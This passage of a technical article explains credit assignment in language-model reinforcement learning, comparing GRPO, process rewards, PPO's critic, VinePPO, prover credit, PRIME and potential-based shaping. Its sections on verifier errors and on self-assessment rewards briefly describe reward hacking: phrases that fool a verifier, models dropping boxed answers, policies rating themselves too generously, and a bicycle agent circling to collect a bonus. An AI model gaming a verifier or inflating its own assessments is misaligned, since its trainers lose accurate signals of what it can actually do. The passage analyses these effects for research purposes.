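DeepSeek had reached the opposite result a year earlier. *DeepSeekMath*, the paper that introduced GRPO, tested the algorithm on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, once with a reward model that scored each finished solution and once with a PRM that scored every step. The team normalized the step scores by subtracting the average across all steps in the group and dividing by the standard deviation, then credited each token with the sum of the normalized scores from its own step onwards. Step rewards did better on both GSM8K and MATH.

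The outcome reward in that comparison came from a model trained on whether answers were correct, whereas R1-Zero's reward came from a program. The PRM was therefore being compared with another imperfect model. The policy was also about 500 times smaller than R1-Zero and had already been trained on worked solutions.

Solution length may matter most. *DeepSeekMath* capped solutions at 1,024 tokens in its main experiment, which used a seven-billion-parameter model. A PRM can grade a short, orderly solution fairly easily, but R1-Zero wrote long ones in which it often withdrew earlier claims. According to the supplement, it is hard for a critic to predict the result from a partial solution that the model may later revise. A PRM faces a related problem, since a wrong step may be harmless if the model goes on to correct it. Because the two projects differed in all these ways, their results don't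 contradict each other, and neither shows which difference was decisive.

*DeepSeekMath* also provides evidence on whether reinforcement learning finds new methods. When the model answered a question many times, training made its most common answer correct more often, but did not increase the chance that at least one answer was correct. The model became more reliable at problems it could already sometimes solve. The paper suggests that its familiar training questions and simple sampling may explain this.

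Later comparisons are mixed, and whether step supervision helps depends on its design. *GRPO-VPS* (2026) compared GRPO with outcome reward alone against two methods that also supervise intermediate steps. On one model, GRPO averaged 41.0% over four benchmarks, the rival method S-GRPO 39.1%, and the paper's own method 43.6%. On another model, the averages were 51.2%, 49.6% and 52.3%, respectively.

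### The step credit inside GRPO

Sullivan and Koller (ICML 2026) argue that outcome reward does take steps into account. When several rollouts begin with the same words, those words in effect receive the average reward of those rollouts. They prove that the resulting update is exactly the one that a PRM with these averages as its step rewards would produce. Each average is a Monte Carlo estimate of value, calculated from rollouts that GRPO samples anyway.

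Suppose four of eight solutions open with step A and three of them succeed, while the other four open with step B and one succeeds. Two of the solutions that open with A have the same second step, C, and both succeed. Half of the eight solutions succeed, so the mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5. Each correct solution gets +1 and each wrong one −1.

| Shared text | Solutions | Successes | Implied step reward | Credit per appearance |
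|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step A | 4 | 3 | 0.75 | +0.5 |
| Step B | 4 | 1 | 0.25 | −0.5 |
| Step C, after A | 2 | 2 | 1 | +1 |

The tokens of step A receive +1 three times and −1 once, a total of +2. The implied PRM gives A a reward of 0.75, which the usual GRPO calculation turns into (0.75 − 0.5) / 0.5 = +0.5. Over four appearances, this also totals +2. Only the totals matter, because the policy gives a token the same probability in every solution with the same text before it, so the token's log-probability has the same gradient in all four solutions. The proof repeats this argument at every point where solutions diverge.

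The implied credit compares a step with the group's average, whereas true step credit compares it with the situation just before the step. Step C raised the success rate from 0.75 to 1, which would give it +0.5 on this scale, but it gets +1 because solutions with A already succeeded more often than average. This excess averages out over many groups, for the reason Pang and Wang give. Small groups also make the estimates rough. If A and B each led to success half the time, their success counts would still differ by two or more in 29% of groups like this one.

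The proof relies on the two conditions mentioned earlier, one update per batch and equal weight for every token. The original version of GRPO doesn't meet the second condition because it averages over each solution separately, so a shared opening counts for less in a long solution than in a short one. R1-Zero's training didn't strictly meet the first condition either. It divided each batch of 8,192 rollouts into sixteen parts and updated the policy after each, so the policy had already changed by the second part.

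The need for identical wording matters more. If all eight solutions begin differently, the implied PRM is just the outcome reward. Sullivan and Koller found some overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 groups of six, and in all 1,100 groups of 36. This test is lenient because a single shared opening token counts as overlap. The shared portion grew as accuracy levelled off, so step credit covered the most text when the policy had little left to learn.

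Sullivan and Koller also use the proof to identify what they consider a flaw in GRPO. The update counts a shared step once for every solution that contains it. In the example, it pushes step B down four times, even though one of the solutions that opened with B succeeded, so the policy becomes less likely to repeat that solution's opening. It also pushes step A up four times, which makes the policy less likely to try other openings. Their modified algorithm, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of solutions that share it.

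They first tested the change on a toy task in which a small model chose left or right four times. One path earned the highest reward, and paths that began the same way earned negative rewards. In one setting, GRPO never took the best path in the last 50 updates, while λ-GRPO took it 75% of the time. They then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics. Its average accuracy on five benchmarks was 51.8% before this training. Without a penalty for drifting from the starting model, GRPO lowered accuracy to 48.4%, while λ-GRPO raised it to 55.8%. With the penalty, GRPO reached 53.9% and λ-GRPO reached 57.4%. On a one-billion-parameter model, λ-GRPO scored 1.6 points higher than GRPO without the penalty and 0.2 points lower with it.

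The repeated counting is arguably not a flaw. To raise the average success rate, an update should give more weight to steps that the policy takes more often, and counting every appearance does that. Dividing by the count gives rare continuations more influence than their effect on the average justifies. This may help exploration when the group is small, but it changes what the update optimizes.

### When every attempt fails

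The strongest objection to outcome reward still applies to the implied PRM. If all eight solutions are wrong, each shared step has an average outcome of zero and gets no credit.

Sampling more solutions helps if success is only moderately rare. If the policy solves a problem one time in twenty, R1-Zero's 16 rollouts per question include at least one success 56% of the time, and the 64 used in *DeepSeekMath* include one 96% of the time. If the policy solves a problem one time in a thousand, even 64 rollouts include a success only 6% of the time.

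Training on easier problems can also help a model solve harder ones. R1-Zero began with an AIME accuracy of 15.6%, which gave it many correct answers to learn from. But this progress can be slow. In the experiments by Agrawal and colleagues described earlier, most of the problems that were unsolved before training remained unsolved after one pass of GRPO.

Supporters of rewarding only the final answer recommend starting from a stronger model. In DeepSeek's early runs, models with 7 and 16 billion parameters failed to improve meaningfully on AIME and started to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Runs with models of 32 billion parameters or more succeeded. Qwen2-Math-7B later improved too, which suggests that earlier training in mathematics can partly make up for a model's smaller size.

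Developers can also prepare a weaker model for reinforcement learning by training it on a stronger model's solutions. The supplement compares two models built from the same 32-billion-parameter base. One had more than 10,000 reinforcement learning updates and scored 47.0% on AIME 2024. The other imitated solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, without reinforcement learning, and scored 72.6%. Lambert describes training on written-out reasoning first as crucial to scaling reinforcement learning well.

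Training a model to imitate a stronger model's solutions before reinforcement learning is effective, but it weakens the claim that outcome reward is enough. A model that imitates a complete solution gets a target for every token, which is more detailed guidance than any process reward model gives. Much of the step-by-step teaching has therefore moved to this earlier stage, where it cannot distort the reward. The most capable models have no stronger model to imitate, so they are still left with problems that they never solve.

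### Open models in 2026

Technical reports on open models from 2026 generally keep the outcome as the main reward, but several also regulate intermediate steps. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot AI's report on a model that divides tasks among copies of itself, describes rewards that a program can check. Training updates only the copy that assigns the work and leaves the others frozen, partly because a single result doesn't reveal which copy deserves the credit. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), a survey, gives the coordinating copy's reward as

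r = r_perf + λ₁ · r_parallel + λ₂ · r_finish

where r_perf is the outcome of the task, r_parallel rewards real time savings from working in parallel, and r_finish rewards getting every assigned part finished. The last two encourage the model to try dividing up the work. Moonshot AI gradually reduces λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, so by the end only the outcome counts and the model gains nothing from creating needless copies.

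*Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), a report on a model for scientific work, instead keeps its process signal throughout. A verifier decides whether a session succeeded, and every message the model wrote in that session shares the resulting credit. A separate check then reduces the credit of any message with a definite error, such as a malformed output or a repeated tool call. This check applies only to successful sessions, so a failed session earns no extra credit for avoiding such errors.

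Researchers who work on long agent tasks disagree about how far to rely on final-answer rewards. *RLVP* (2026) warns that most learned step rewards fail when a policy trains hard against them, and favours penalties that a program can verify. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) accepts that outcome rewards can bring out reasoning, but argues that over a long task they cannot separate useful actions from redundant or mistaken ones. It proposes step rewards based on checks in a formal language.

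Some leading models now learn from detailed feedback without step rewards. According to Lambert, DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra share a recipe in which developers train several specialist models and then combine them into one. The combined model writes its own solutions and learns to match the probabilities that the specialists give to each next token. DeepSeek, which rejected PRMs for R1, thus trains its newer model on a signal from the specialists for every token.

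## The case for working out step credit from outcomes

A third group of researchers agrees with supporters of step rewards that some steps deserve more credit than others, and with supporters of outcome reward that nobody should have to define a good step. They judge a step by whether it makes a correct result more likely, so a step can earn credit even if it would look odd to a labeller.

Researchers who take this view have to explain what better step credit would add, because Pang and Wang proved that, over many rollouts, equal credit already moves the policy in the same direction as credit based on the true changes in value. More accurate credit from the same outcomes can make each update less noisy, but it can't change the direction of the average update. PPO's critic and VinePPO are designed to reduce this noise. Two other methods also use a second model, whose scores can add information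 missing from the policy's own rollouts.

### PPO's critic

PPO takes step credit from its critic, the model that learns to predict the final reward from a partial solution. If V̂(sₜ) is the prediction just before token t, the basic credit for that token is the change in the prediction:

δₜ = V̂(sₜ₊₁) − V̂(sₜ)

At the last token, the actual reward replaces V̂(sₜ₊₁). PPO usually adds a shrinking share of the later changes, a method known as generalized advantage estimation:

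Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

The designer chooses λ between 0 and 1. Suppose a perfect critic scored the wrong solution to the fraction problem, and its four steps changed the value by +0.25, −0.50, 0 and −0.25. With λ at 0, the set-up in step 1 gets only its own change, +0.25. With λ at 1, it gets the sum of all four changes, −0.50. With λ at 0.5, it gets −0.03.

A low λ separates the steps well but relies heavily on the critic. Raising λ makes the average update less sensitive to the critic's errors but adds noise from later steps. At λ = 1, the only prediction left in the sum is V̂(sₜ), which doesn't depend on the token the policy chooses next, so its errors don't bias the average update.

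For a seven-billion-parameter model, Kazemnejad and colleagues put the critic's memory use at 112 gigabytes, which doubles the total.

Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that critics estimate the value of partial solutions poorly. They trained DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH with PPO, sampled 256 continuations from each step of its solutions, and treated the success rate as the true value. They counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that rate. The critic's accuracy started low and gradually rose to 65%. It often gave high values to partial solutions that almost never succeeded, and low values to promising ones. Its errors also grew towards the end of solutions. The team suspects that the critic memorizes familiar openings and generalizes poorly to the more varied text that follows.

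In a more direct test of step credit, the team sampled five possible next steps from the same point and checked whether the critic gave its highest prediction to the best one. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time, and for most of training the critic did little better.

By the usual check, the critic had seemed well trained, with its predictions accounting for 70–90% of the variation in results. But a critic can predict results well just by distinguishing easy problems from hard ones, while step credit depends on comparing two versions of the same solution, whose values may differ only slightly.

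### VinePPO

VinePPO, which the same team introduced in 2024, replaces the critic with Monte-Carlo credit, based on K continuations from each point:

V̂(s) = correct continuations from s / K

credit of a step = V̂(after the step) − V̂(before the step)

Every token in the step gets the same credit. The K continuations are used only to estimate value, not to train the policy. The estimates are right on average for any K, and a larger K makes them less noisy.

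The team usually set K to 9. In the fraction problem, the slip in step 2 has a true credit of −0.50, and the harmless rewriting in step 3 has a true credit of 0. With nine continuations from before each step and nine from after it, both estimates have a standard deviation of about 0.20. The rewriting will often get some undeserved credit or blame, but rarely as much as the slip gets.

VinePPO's estimates fell within 0.05 of the true value 70–90% of the time, and they were far more reliable than the critic's for picking the best of five next steps. The first result makes sampling look somewhat more accurate than it is. If the true value is 0.5, an estimate from nine continuations cannot fall within 0.05 of it, since the nearest possible estimates are 4/9 and 5/9. The 70–90% figure therefore implies that most of the partial solutions were already close to certain success or failure, where a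 few samples are enough.

The main experiments used two base models, each first fine-tuned on the training problems for the relevant test. Every method then trained on 64 rollouts per problem, and VinePPO kept the settings tuned for PPO.

| Model and test | Before reinforcement learning | GRPO | PPO | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RhoMath 1.1B, GSM8K | 40.3% | 44.6% | 50.1% | 53.4% |
| RhoMath 1.1B, MATH | 15.5% | 17.8% | 18.1% | 23.0% |
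| DeepSeekMath 7B, GSM8K | 69.6% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 80.1% |
| DeepSeekMath 7B, MATH | 32.8% | 36.4% | 42.8% | 46.0% |

The 64 rollouts don't include VinePPO's continuations, so the methods generated very different amounts of text. The team also measured how long each method took on the same hardware. A VinePPO update took up to five times as long as a PPO update for the small model and up to twice as long for the large one, but VinePPO needed far fewer updates. On MATH, it matched PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time for the small model and two thirds of the time for the large one.

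More sampling also improved results. On MATH, the small model reached 19.9% with one continuation per point, 21.2% with three and 23.0% with nine. Kazemnejad and colleagues explain this by contrasting language models with the game-playing systems for which researchers developed these algorithms. A game-playing policy usually starts out acting at random, so computation is best used for more attempts. They argue that a language model benefits more from careful updates because it starts out capable.

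Later work supports the claim that sampled credit identifies useful steps, but not the claim that it saves computation. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each solution at five points and sampled continuations from each. They isolated the part of the resulting update that reweighting whole solutions could not produce, and compared its direction with a separate estimate of the direction that would raise accuracy. The cosine similarity was 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they shuffled the credits within each solution, it fell to about zero.

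For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, sampled credit was 1.5 percentage points ahead of GRPO after the same number of updates in one set-up, and showed no advantage in another. The continuations made up 91% of all the tokens generated, and GRPO did much better when both methods used the same number of tokens or the same GPU time. Kazemnejad and colleagues reported that sampled credit saved time relative to PPO, which has to train a critic, but GRPO needs neither a critic nor continuations.

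### Progress under a different policy

Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, also credit a step with the change in the chance of success, but they measure that chance for a different policy, which they call the prover. They add this credit to the outcome reward, so that a step's total is

Q(s, a) + α · Aᵖ(s, a)

Here Q is the training policy's chance of success after taking step a from the partial solution s, Aᵖ is how much the step changes the prover's chance of success, and α is the weight given to that change. The prover has much the same role as the "completer" in *Math-Shepherd*, but *Math-Shepherd* scored a step by whether the completer could succeed afterwards, not by how much the step had helped. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded a policy for a strong prover's chance of success, rather than for the change in it, the policy learned to rephrase the question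 repeatedly, because the prover could still solve the problem from there.

The formula also shows why the prover should differ from the policy. If they are the same, Aᵖ is simply Q − V, where V is the policy's chance of success before the step. The total becomes

Q + α(Q − V) = (1 + α)Q − αV

V is the same for every step the policy might take next, so it has no effect on the average update. The remaining term is Q multiplied by 1 + α, so the average update has the same direction as the update from outcome reward alone but is larger.

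Setlur and colleagues describe VinePPO as the special case where the prover is the policy, and they use this argument to conclude that its gains must be smaller than those from a well-chosen prover. The algebra is correct for average updates, but it leaves out the reduction in noise, which is VinePPO's purpose.

They also compared the two kinds of credit in a toy task where noise was not the main problem. A small network wrote sequences of ten tokens and earned a reward only if a hidden sequence of five appeared in full. One version made little progress when trained on its own chance of success at each step, even though the team estimated that chance very accurately. Another added credit from a prover and reached 100% accuracy within 350 updates. However, the team had built the prover around the hidden sequence, so its credit gave the network information it would otherwise have had to find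 by luck.

### Choosing a prover

A prover that always succeeds or always fails is useless, because no step changes its chance of success. In the toy task, only provers of intermediate strength helped. Setlur and colleagues prove that the guaranteed improvement from an update grows as the prover distinguishes more sharply between the steps the policy takes, and shrinks if the prover's credits conflict with the policy's own.

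One way to make a suitable prover is to let the policy try K times and count a success if any attempt is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, this "best-of-K" prover succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − q)ᴷ.

| Policy's chance before and after a step | Policy's own credit | Credit from best of 4 | Credit from best of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 0.25 → 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.0001 |

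Best of 4 triples the credit for progress on the hard problem and leaves the credit on the easier one unchanged. Best of 32 does as well on the hard problem but gives almost no credit for progress on the easier one, because it almost always solves it. When the team used prover credit to guide a search through possible solutions, best of 4 worked better than best of 2 or best of 32 for a two-billion-parameter model.

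The prover can also be weaker than the policy. In reinforcement learning, a two-billion-parameter prover gave better results than a nine-billion-parameter one, even when the policy had nine billion parameters. Unlike in imitation, the policy does not copy the prover's solutions, and it can surpass the prover as long as some of the policy's steps help the prover more than others.

Running the prover after every step of every rollout would be slow, so the team trained a model, called a "process advantage verifier", to predict the credit. They sampled complete solutions from the prover, sampled more continuations from points along those solutions, and trained the verifier on the resulting success rates. Most of the sampling therefore happens before reinforcement learning begins.

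The team tested the verifier by training two Gemma models, with two and nine billion parameters, on MATH. Accuracy rose by 11% for the smaller model and 15% for the larger, in both cases over 7% more than with outcome reward alone. The models also reached a given accuracy with five to six times fewer samples during reinforcement learning, not counting the solutions sampled to train the verifier. Combined with a search, the trained policy also solved problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts.

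Setlur and colleagues attribute these gains mainly to exploration. Outcome reward lowers the probability of every step in a failed solution, while a prover can still reward the steps that made progress. The policy then samples those steps more often and may eventually complete a solution that builds on them.

Both provers became weaker than the policy within a few updates, though the fixed verifier continued to help. The team expected that updating the prover during training would work better but could not test this. They also could not say how to choose the best prover for a policy that keeps changing.

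### PRIME

Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, proposed a method that avoids both a prover and extra continuations. PRIME uses the implicit rewards described earlier, computed from the probabilities of a scoring model and a reference model. The score of a whole solution y is

r(y) = β · log [π_score(y) / π_ref(y)]

where β is a constant, 0.05 in their experiments. Training turns this score into a predicted probability that the solution is correct, using the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ʳ), and adjusts the scoring model to bring the prediction closer to the verifier's verdict.

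Token credit then follows from how language models assign probabilities. The probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the text before it. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so

r(y) = Σₜ β · log [π_score(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎) / π_ref(yₜ | y₍<ₜ₎)]

Each term in the sum is the score of one token. Suppose a solution has three tokens, and the scoring model makes them 2, 1 and 4 times as likely as the reference model does. Their scores are 0.035, 0 and 0.069, which add up to 0.104. The whole solution has the same score, since the scoring model makes it 8 times as likely.

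This sum does not by itself show that the right tokens get the credit, because many other sets of scores would have the same total. A further step gives the individual scores a meaning. The scoring model's probability for a partial solution equals the total probability of all the complete solutions that begin with it. Working this through gives

total score so far = β · log (average of e^(r/β) over the reference model's continuations)

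Each token's score is therefore the change in an average of future outcome scores. This resembles the change in value that VinePPO measures, but the average is over continuations the reference model would write, not the current policy, and the exponential gives much more weight to the highest-scoring ones. PRIME never samples these continuations. The average is implicit in the scoring model's probabilities, so its accuracy depends on how good that model is.

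One round of training has the following steps:

1. The policy writes four solutions to each of 256 problems, and the verifier checks them.
2. A filter removes problems that were too easy or too hard.
3. The scoring and reference models process the remaining solutions to produce token scores.
4. The verifier's results update the scoring model.
5. The token scores and the outcome rewards together update the policy.

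In the last step, each token gets credit for its own score and the scores of all later tokens, less a baseline, plus the usual outcome advantage:

Aₜ = Σₛ≥ₜ γˢ⁻ᵗ [r(yₛ) − b] + [R − b′]

Here R is the outcome reward, γ discounts later scores, and b and b′ are averages from the other solutions to the same problem. If γ is 1, the later scores add up to the score of the whole solution minus the total already reached. That total is the same whichever token comes next, so it doesn't affect the average update. Apart from the baseline, the token scores then have the same average effect as a learned score for the whole solution, and how that score is split between tokens mainly affects the noise.

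### PRIME's results

The team fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 230,000 worked solutions. PRIME then raised its average on seven mathematics and programming benchmarks from 28.8% to 43.9%. That gain comes from reinforcement learning as a whole, so to find the effect of the token scores, the team also trained the model with outcome reward alone for 240 updates. PRIME reached the same training reward in 40% as many updates, which is the basis for its claimed 2.5-fold gain in sample efficiency, and its final training reward was 6.9% higher.

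The gap on the benchmarks was smaller. After 240 updates, PRIME averaged 41.0%. Cui and colleagues report an average of 36.9% for outcome reward alone, but the seven scores they list average 38.1%, which would reduce PRIME's lead from 4.1 points to 2.9. Both models scored 20.0% on AIME 2024.

PRIME trains and runs an additional model, but it generates no more text than training with ordinary outcome reward does. Cui and colleagues estimate that methods based on sampled continuations need about ten times as many rollouts.

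They also trained a scoring model in advance on 500,000 additional solutions from other models. When they left it fixed, it was accurate at first but grew steadily worse at telling the policy's right answers from its wrong ones. Scoring models that learned from the policy's latest rollouts improved instead. The best results came from a scoring model that started as a copy of the policy. It was also identical to the reference model at the start, so it initially gave every token a score of zero and learned to score tokens only from the policy's rollouts.

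A probability ratio is not necessarily a good guide to step credit. In Singh and colleagues' gradient test, a PRIME-style reward had no measurable agreement with the direction that would raise accuracy (a cosine of −0.01). They computed the ratio from the policy itself, without a scoring model trained to predict correctness. The result suggests that training on outcome labels is essential, but it doesn't refute PRIME, which includes that training.

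### Comparing the four methods

| Method | What it learns | What it samples beyond ordinary rollouts | What can go stale |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO's critic | A value model, alongside the policy | Nothing | The critic, if the policy changes faster than it learns |
| VinePPO | Nothing | Continuations from every step, throughout training | Nothing |
| Prover credit | A model of the prover's progress, in advance | Solutions and continuations from the prover, in advance | The prover and the model that predicts its progress |
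| PRIME | A scoring model, on outcome labels | Nothing | The scoring model, if its updates stop |

VinePPO derives step credit from outcomes most directly. Its estimates come from the current policy and the verifier, and their only error is sampling noise, but it has to generate a great deal of text to get them. The critic and PRIME reuse rollouts that training needs anyway, but both depend on a network generalizing correctly from whole solutions to parts of them. The critic ranks next steps almost at random, which shows that such a network can predict results well and still fail to generalize in this way.

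Prover credit departs furthest from the policy's own outcomes. The designer chooses whose success counts, which changes the credit each step gets, though nobody defines what a good step is. Using success other than the policy's own also lets the credit provide information that the policy's outcomes don't contain.

Setlur and colleagues found that a fixed verifier continued to raise accuracy, while Cui and colleagues found that a fixed scoring model lost accuracy and did worse than an updated one. These results conflict less than they seem to, because a fixed model may help for a while and still be worse than one that keeps learning.

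### Errors in the verifier

Credit derived from outcomes inherits the verifier's errors. How much harm they do depends on whether they are random. Suppose a verifier rejects a share m of correct answers and accepts a share f of wrong ones. A partial solution with value V then appears to have the value

V(1 − m) + (1 − V)f = f + (1 − m − f)V

The change in apparent value across a step is (1 − m − f) times the true change. If the verifier rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones, every step gets 85% of the credit it should. The slip in the fraction problem would get −0.43 instead of −0.50. Training would be slower, but it would still make the right steps more likely.

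Verifier errors that depend on what the policy writes are more serious. If a phrase makes the verifier accept a wrong answer, adding that phrase raises the measured chance of success, and the step that contains it gets the credit. Accurate attribution could make this worse because it concentrates the reward on the step that caused the false acceptance, while GRPO spreads the reward over the whole solution.

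Singh and colleagues observed a mild case. Their default verifier checked the boxed answer, or the last number in the solution if there was no box. Models gradually stopped boxing their answers. A stricter verifier prevented this without reducing accuracy.

Outcome reward has the same weakness, so this objection favours neither approach. It does favour step labels from people, who can reject a bad step even when the verifier accepts the answer.

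### Problems with no successes

VinePPO gives a step no credit when every continuation fails, even if the step made progress. If a step raises the chance of success from zero to 1%, there is still a 91% chance that all nine continuations fail and the step gets no credit. PRIME filters out problems that are too hard for the policy, so the policy doesn't learn from them.

A critic is a partial exception. It can still give different credit to the steps of a failed solution, because its predictions may rise and fall based on what it learned from other problems, but that credit is only as reliable as the critic. A prover that sometimes succeeds where the policy fails can also help, but someone has to find one.

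Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, take another approach, for agents that search for information. Instead of waiting for a success, they measure how predictable the correct answer has become. After each tool call, such as a search or the opening of a page, a frozen copy of the starting model computes the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens, given everything the agent has seen. Let d be the negative of this number plus a small constant, so that d shrinks as the answer becomes easier to predict. The basic credit for a tool call is

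credit = log (d before / d after)

If a search reduces d from 4 to 2, it receives a credit of log 2, or 0.69. Repeating the search leaves d at 2 and adds no credit. Opening a page that reduces d to 1 adds another 0.69. The total, 1.39, depends only on the first and last values of d, so the agent can't increase it by adding pointless calls. An agent that finds the right page and then gives a wrong answer still gets credit for finding the page.

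The basic credit can come too late, because a search may only return a list of links and the answer may become predictable only once the agent opens one. The full method therefore averages credit over the next few calls, so the total no longer depends only on the endpoints. It also adds the ordinary outcome advantage.

On BrowseComp-Plus, a test of difficult searches in a fixed collection of documents, the method raised a four-billion-parameter model's score from 7.2% to 35.6% and a 30-billion-parameter model's score from 8.4% to 42.6%. These gains are relative to the untrained models, so they include the effect of the outcome reward. The method needs a known answer that a model can score word by word, but it doesn't need extra continuations. Its step credit comes from the answer key and a frozen model rather than from the policy's successes and failures.

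In *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) have the policy itself judge its progress. Before each action, the agent writes a short assessment that guides what it does. Training also converts the assessment into a reward of +0.1, 0 or −0.1. In ALFWorld, the simulation of household tasks, a four-billion-parameter agent completed 86.7% of tasks after ordinary GRPO, 91.4% when it also wrote assessments, and 96.9% when the assessments counted as rewards. On WebShop, the corresponding figures were 71.9%, 77.3% and 78.1%, so most of the gain there came from writing the assessments rather than rewarding them.

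Such a reward adapts as the policy changes, but the policy could also earn it by assessing itself too generously. Wang and colleagues give the assessments no weight for the first 40 updates, while the agent learns to make them. They then phase the reward in and remove it by update 80, because a permanent bonus of this kind could steer the policy away from completing the task.

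## When an added reward leaves the goal unchanged

The danger that a bonus will draw the policy away from its task was well known before language models. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. The program controlled the handlebars and the rider's lean, and needed about 500 attempts on average to learn to stay upright (Randløv, 1998, *Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?*).

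To help the program find the goal, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. It learned to ride in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 meters, because it earned a reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost nothing on the way back.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, reduces the problem to a row of positions. Each move gives a reward of −1, and reaching the goal gives 100. Suppose the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal. A move forward then gives 2 and a move back gives −1, so the agent gains 1 each time it moves forward and then back. If it repeats this often enough, it collects more than the 100 for reaching the goal. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move back, the two moves total −2, as they did before the bonus.

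### Potential-based shaping

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, turned this repair into a general rule. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds the following reward for moving from s to the next state s′:

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, which shrinks later rewards if it is below 1. The potential might measure closeness to the goal or count completed subgoals. Ng and colleagues proved that a policy is best with this added reward if and only if it is best without it, even if the potential is badly chosen. They also proved that an added reward of any other form can make a worse policy the best one, unless known facts about the task rule this out. Other bonuses may still be harmless in a particular task, but the designer has to show this separately.

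The proof is short for a rollout that passes through states s₀, s₁, … and ends at s_N. Its added rewards sum to

Σᵢ γⁱ[γΦ(sᵢ₊₁) − Φ(sᵢ)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀)

The potential of each state between the first and last is added when the policy enters the state and subtracted when it leaves, so the two cancel. The starting potential Φ(s₀) is the same whatever the policy does, so it can't affect which policy is best. The final potential can affect this, because the policy's choices determine where the rollout ends. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, therefore requires the potential to be zero wherever a rollout stops.

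His counterexample has two end states. The first earns nothing and has a potential of 1,000, while the second earns 100 and has a potential of 10. From a state with zero potential and without discounting, the policy gets 1,000 for entering the first and 110 for entering the second. Withholding the added reward on the last move doesn't solve the problem, because the states just before the end could have the same potentials. Setting the final potential to zero does solve it, because the last move then cancels all the added reward the policy has accumulated. The condition also applies to rollouts that a time limit cuts short, such as a solution that reaches its maximum length.

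### Partial solutions as states

For a language model, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* reports that nearly all training frameworks set γ to 1. With that setting and a final potential of zero, the added rewards from token t to the end sum to −Φ(sₜ). If training credits each token with all the rewards that follow it, the token's credit changes from R, the outcome reward, to

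R − Φ(sₜ)

Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) derive this result in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*. They show that the advantage stays the same because the expected reward for each action and the average over all actions fall by the same amount.

The number Φ(sₜ) depends only on the partial solution, not on the token the policy chooses next. As in Pang and Wang's proof, such a number has no average effect on the update, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the underlying algebra. For any number b(s) that depends only on the state,

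Σₐ π(a | s) ∇ log π(a | s) b(s) = b(s) ∇ Σₐ π(a | s) = b(s) ∇1 = 0

Potential-based rewards therefore change how noisy the update is but not what it aims at.

Under ordinary GRPO, adding potential-based rewards doesn't change the noise in the gradient estimate either. Every rollout in a group starts from the same prompt, so the added rewards lower every total by that prompt's potential, Φ(s₀), and subtracting the group mean cancels the shift.

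Anyone who uses step rewards to teach the policy something its outcomes don't reveal therefore has to give up the guarantee that the goal is unchanged and justify the change to the average update in another way.

### When the potential is the policy's value

The policy's own value is a natural choice for the potential. The added reward for a step is then the change in value, which is the credit VinePPO estimates by sampling. In the wrong solution to the fraction problem, the values were 0.50, 0.75, 0.25, 0.25 and 0, so the added rewards would be 0.25, −0.50, 0 and −0.25.

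| Step | Added reward | Sum of rewards from this step to the end |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Sets up the equation | +0.25 | −0.50 |
| 2. Makes the slip | −0.50 | −0.75 |
| 3. Rewrites the result | 0 | −0.25 |
| 4. Answers 7 | −0.25 | −0.25 |

The outcome reward is 0, so each sum equals 0 minus the value before the step. The whole solution gets −0.50, and the added rewards lower the total of every other solution to this problem by the same 0.50. A correct solution with a value of 0.75 before its last step would get 1 − 0.75 = +0.25 for that step. The potential after the last step is 0, not 1, because the outcome reward already rewards the correct answer.

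The middle column shows the credit PPO would give with λ = 0, when each step keeps only its own change in value, and the last column shows the credit with λ = 1. If the potential is exactly the policy's value, both settings give the same average update. The value of a partial solution already averages over the ways the policy might continue, so later changes in value average to zero, and leaving them out with λ = 0 removes noise.

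When the potential is inaccurate, leaving out the later changes can reinforce the wrong steps. Suppose a critic wrongly raises its estimate from 0.25 to 0.45 after the rewriting in step 3. Step 3 then gets +0.20 and step 4 gets −0.45. If each step keeps only its own change, training makes the pointless rewriting more likely. If each step gets the full sum, step 3 still gets −0.25, because step 4's −0.45 more than cancels the undeserved +0.20. Schulman and colleagues show that credit from a single change is unbiased only when the value estimate is exact.

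The same distinction explains how prover credit can help with exploration. A prover's chance of success is also a potential, and it ends at 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Summing the changes in this chance over the rest of the solution would only add more outcome reward and subtract a number fixed by the partial solution. Setlur and colleagues instead credit each step with only its own change. This can reward steps that the policy can't yet turn into a correct solution, but the theorem then no longer guarantees that the goal stays the same.

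### What the theorem leaves open

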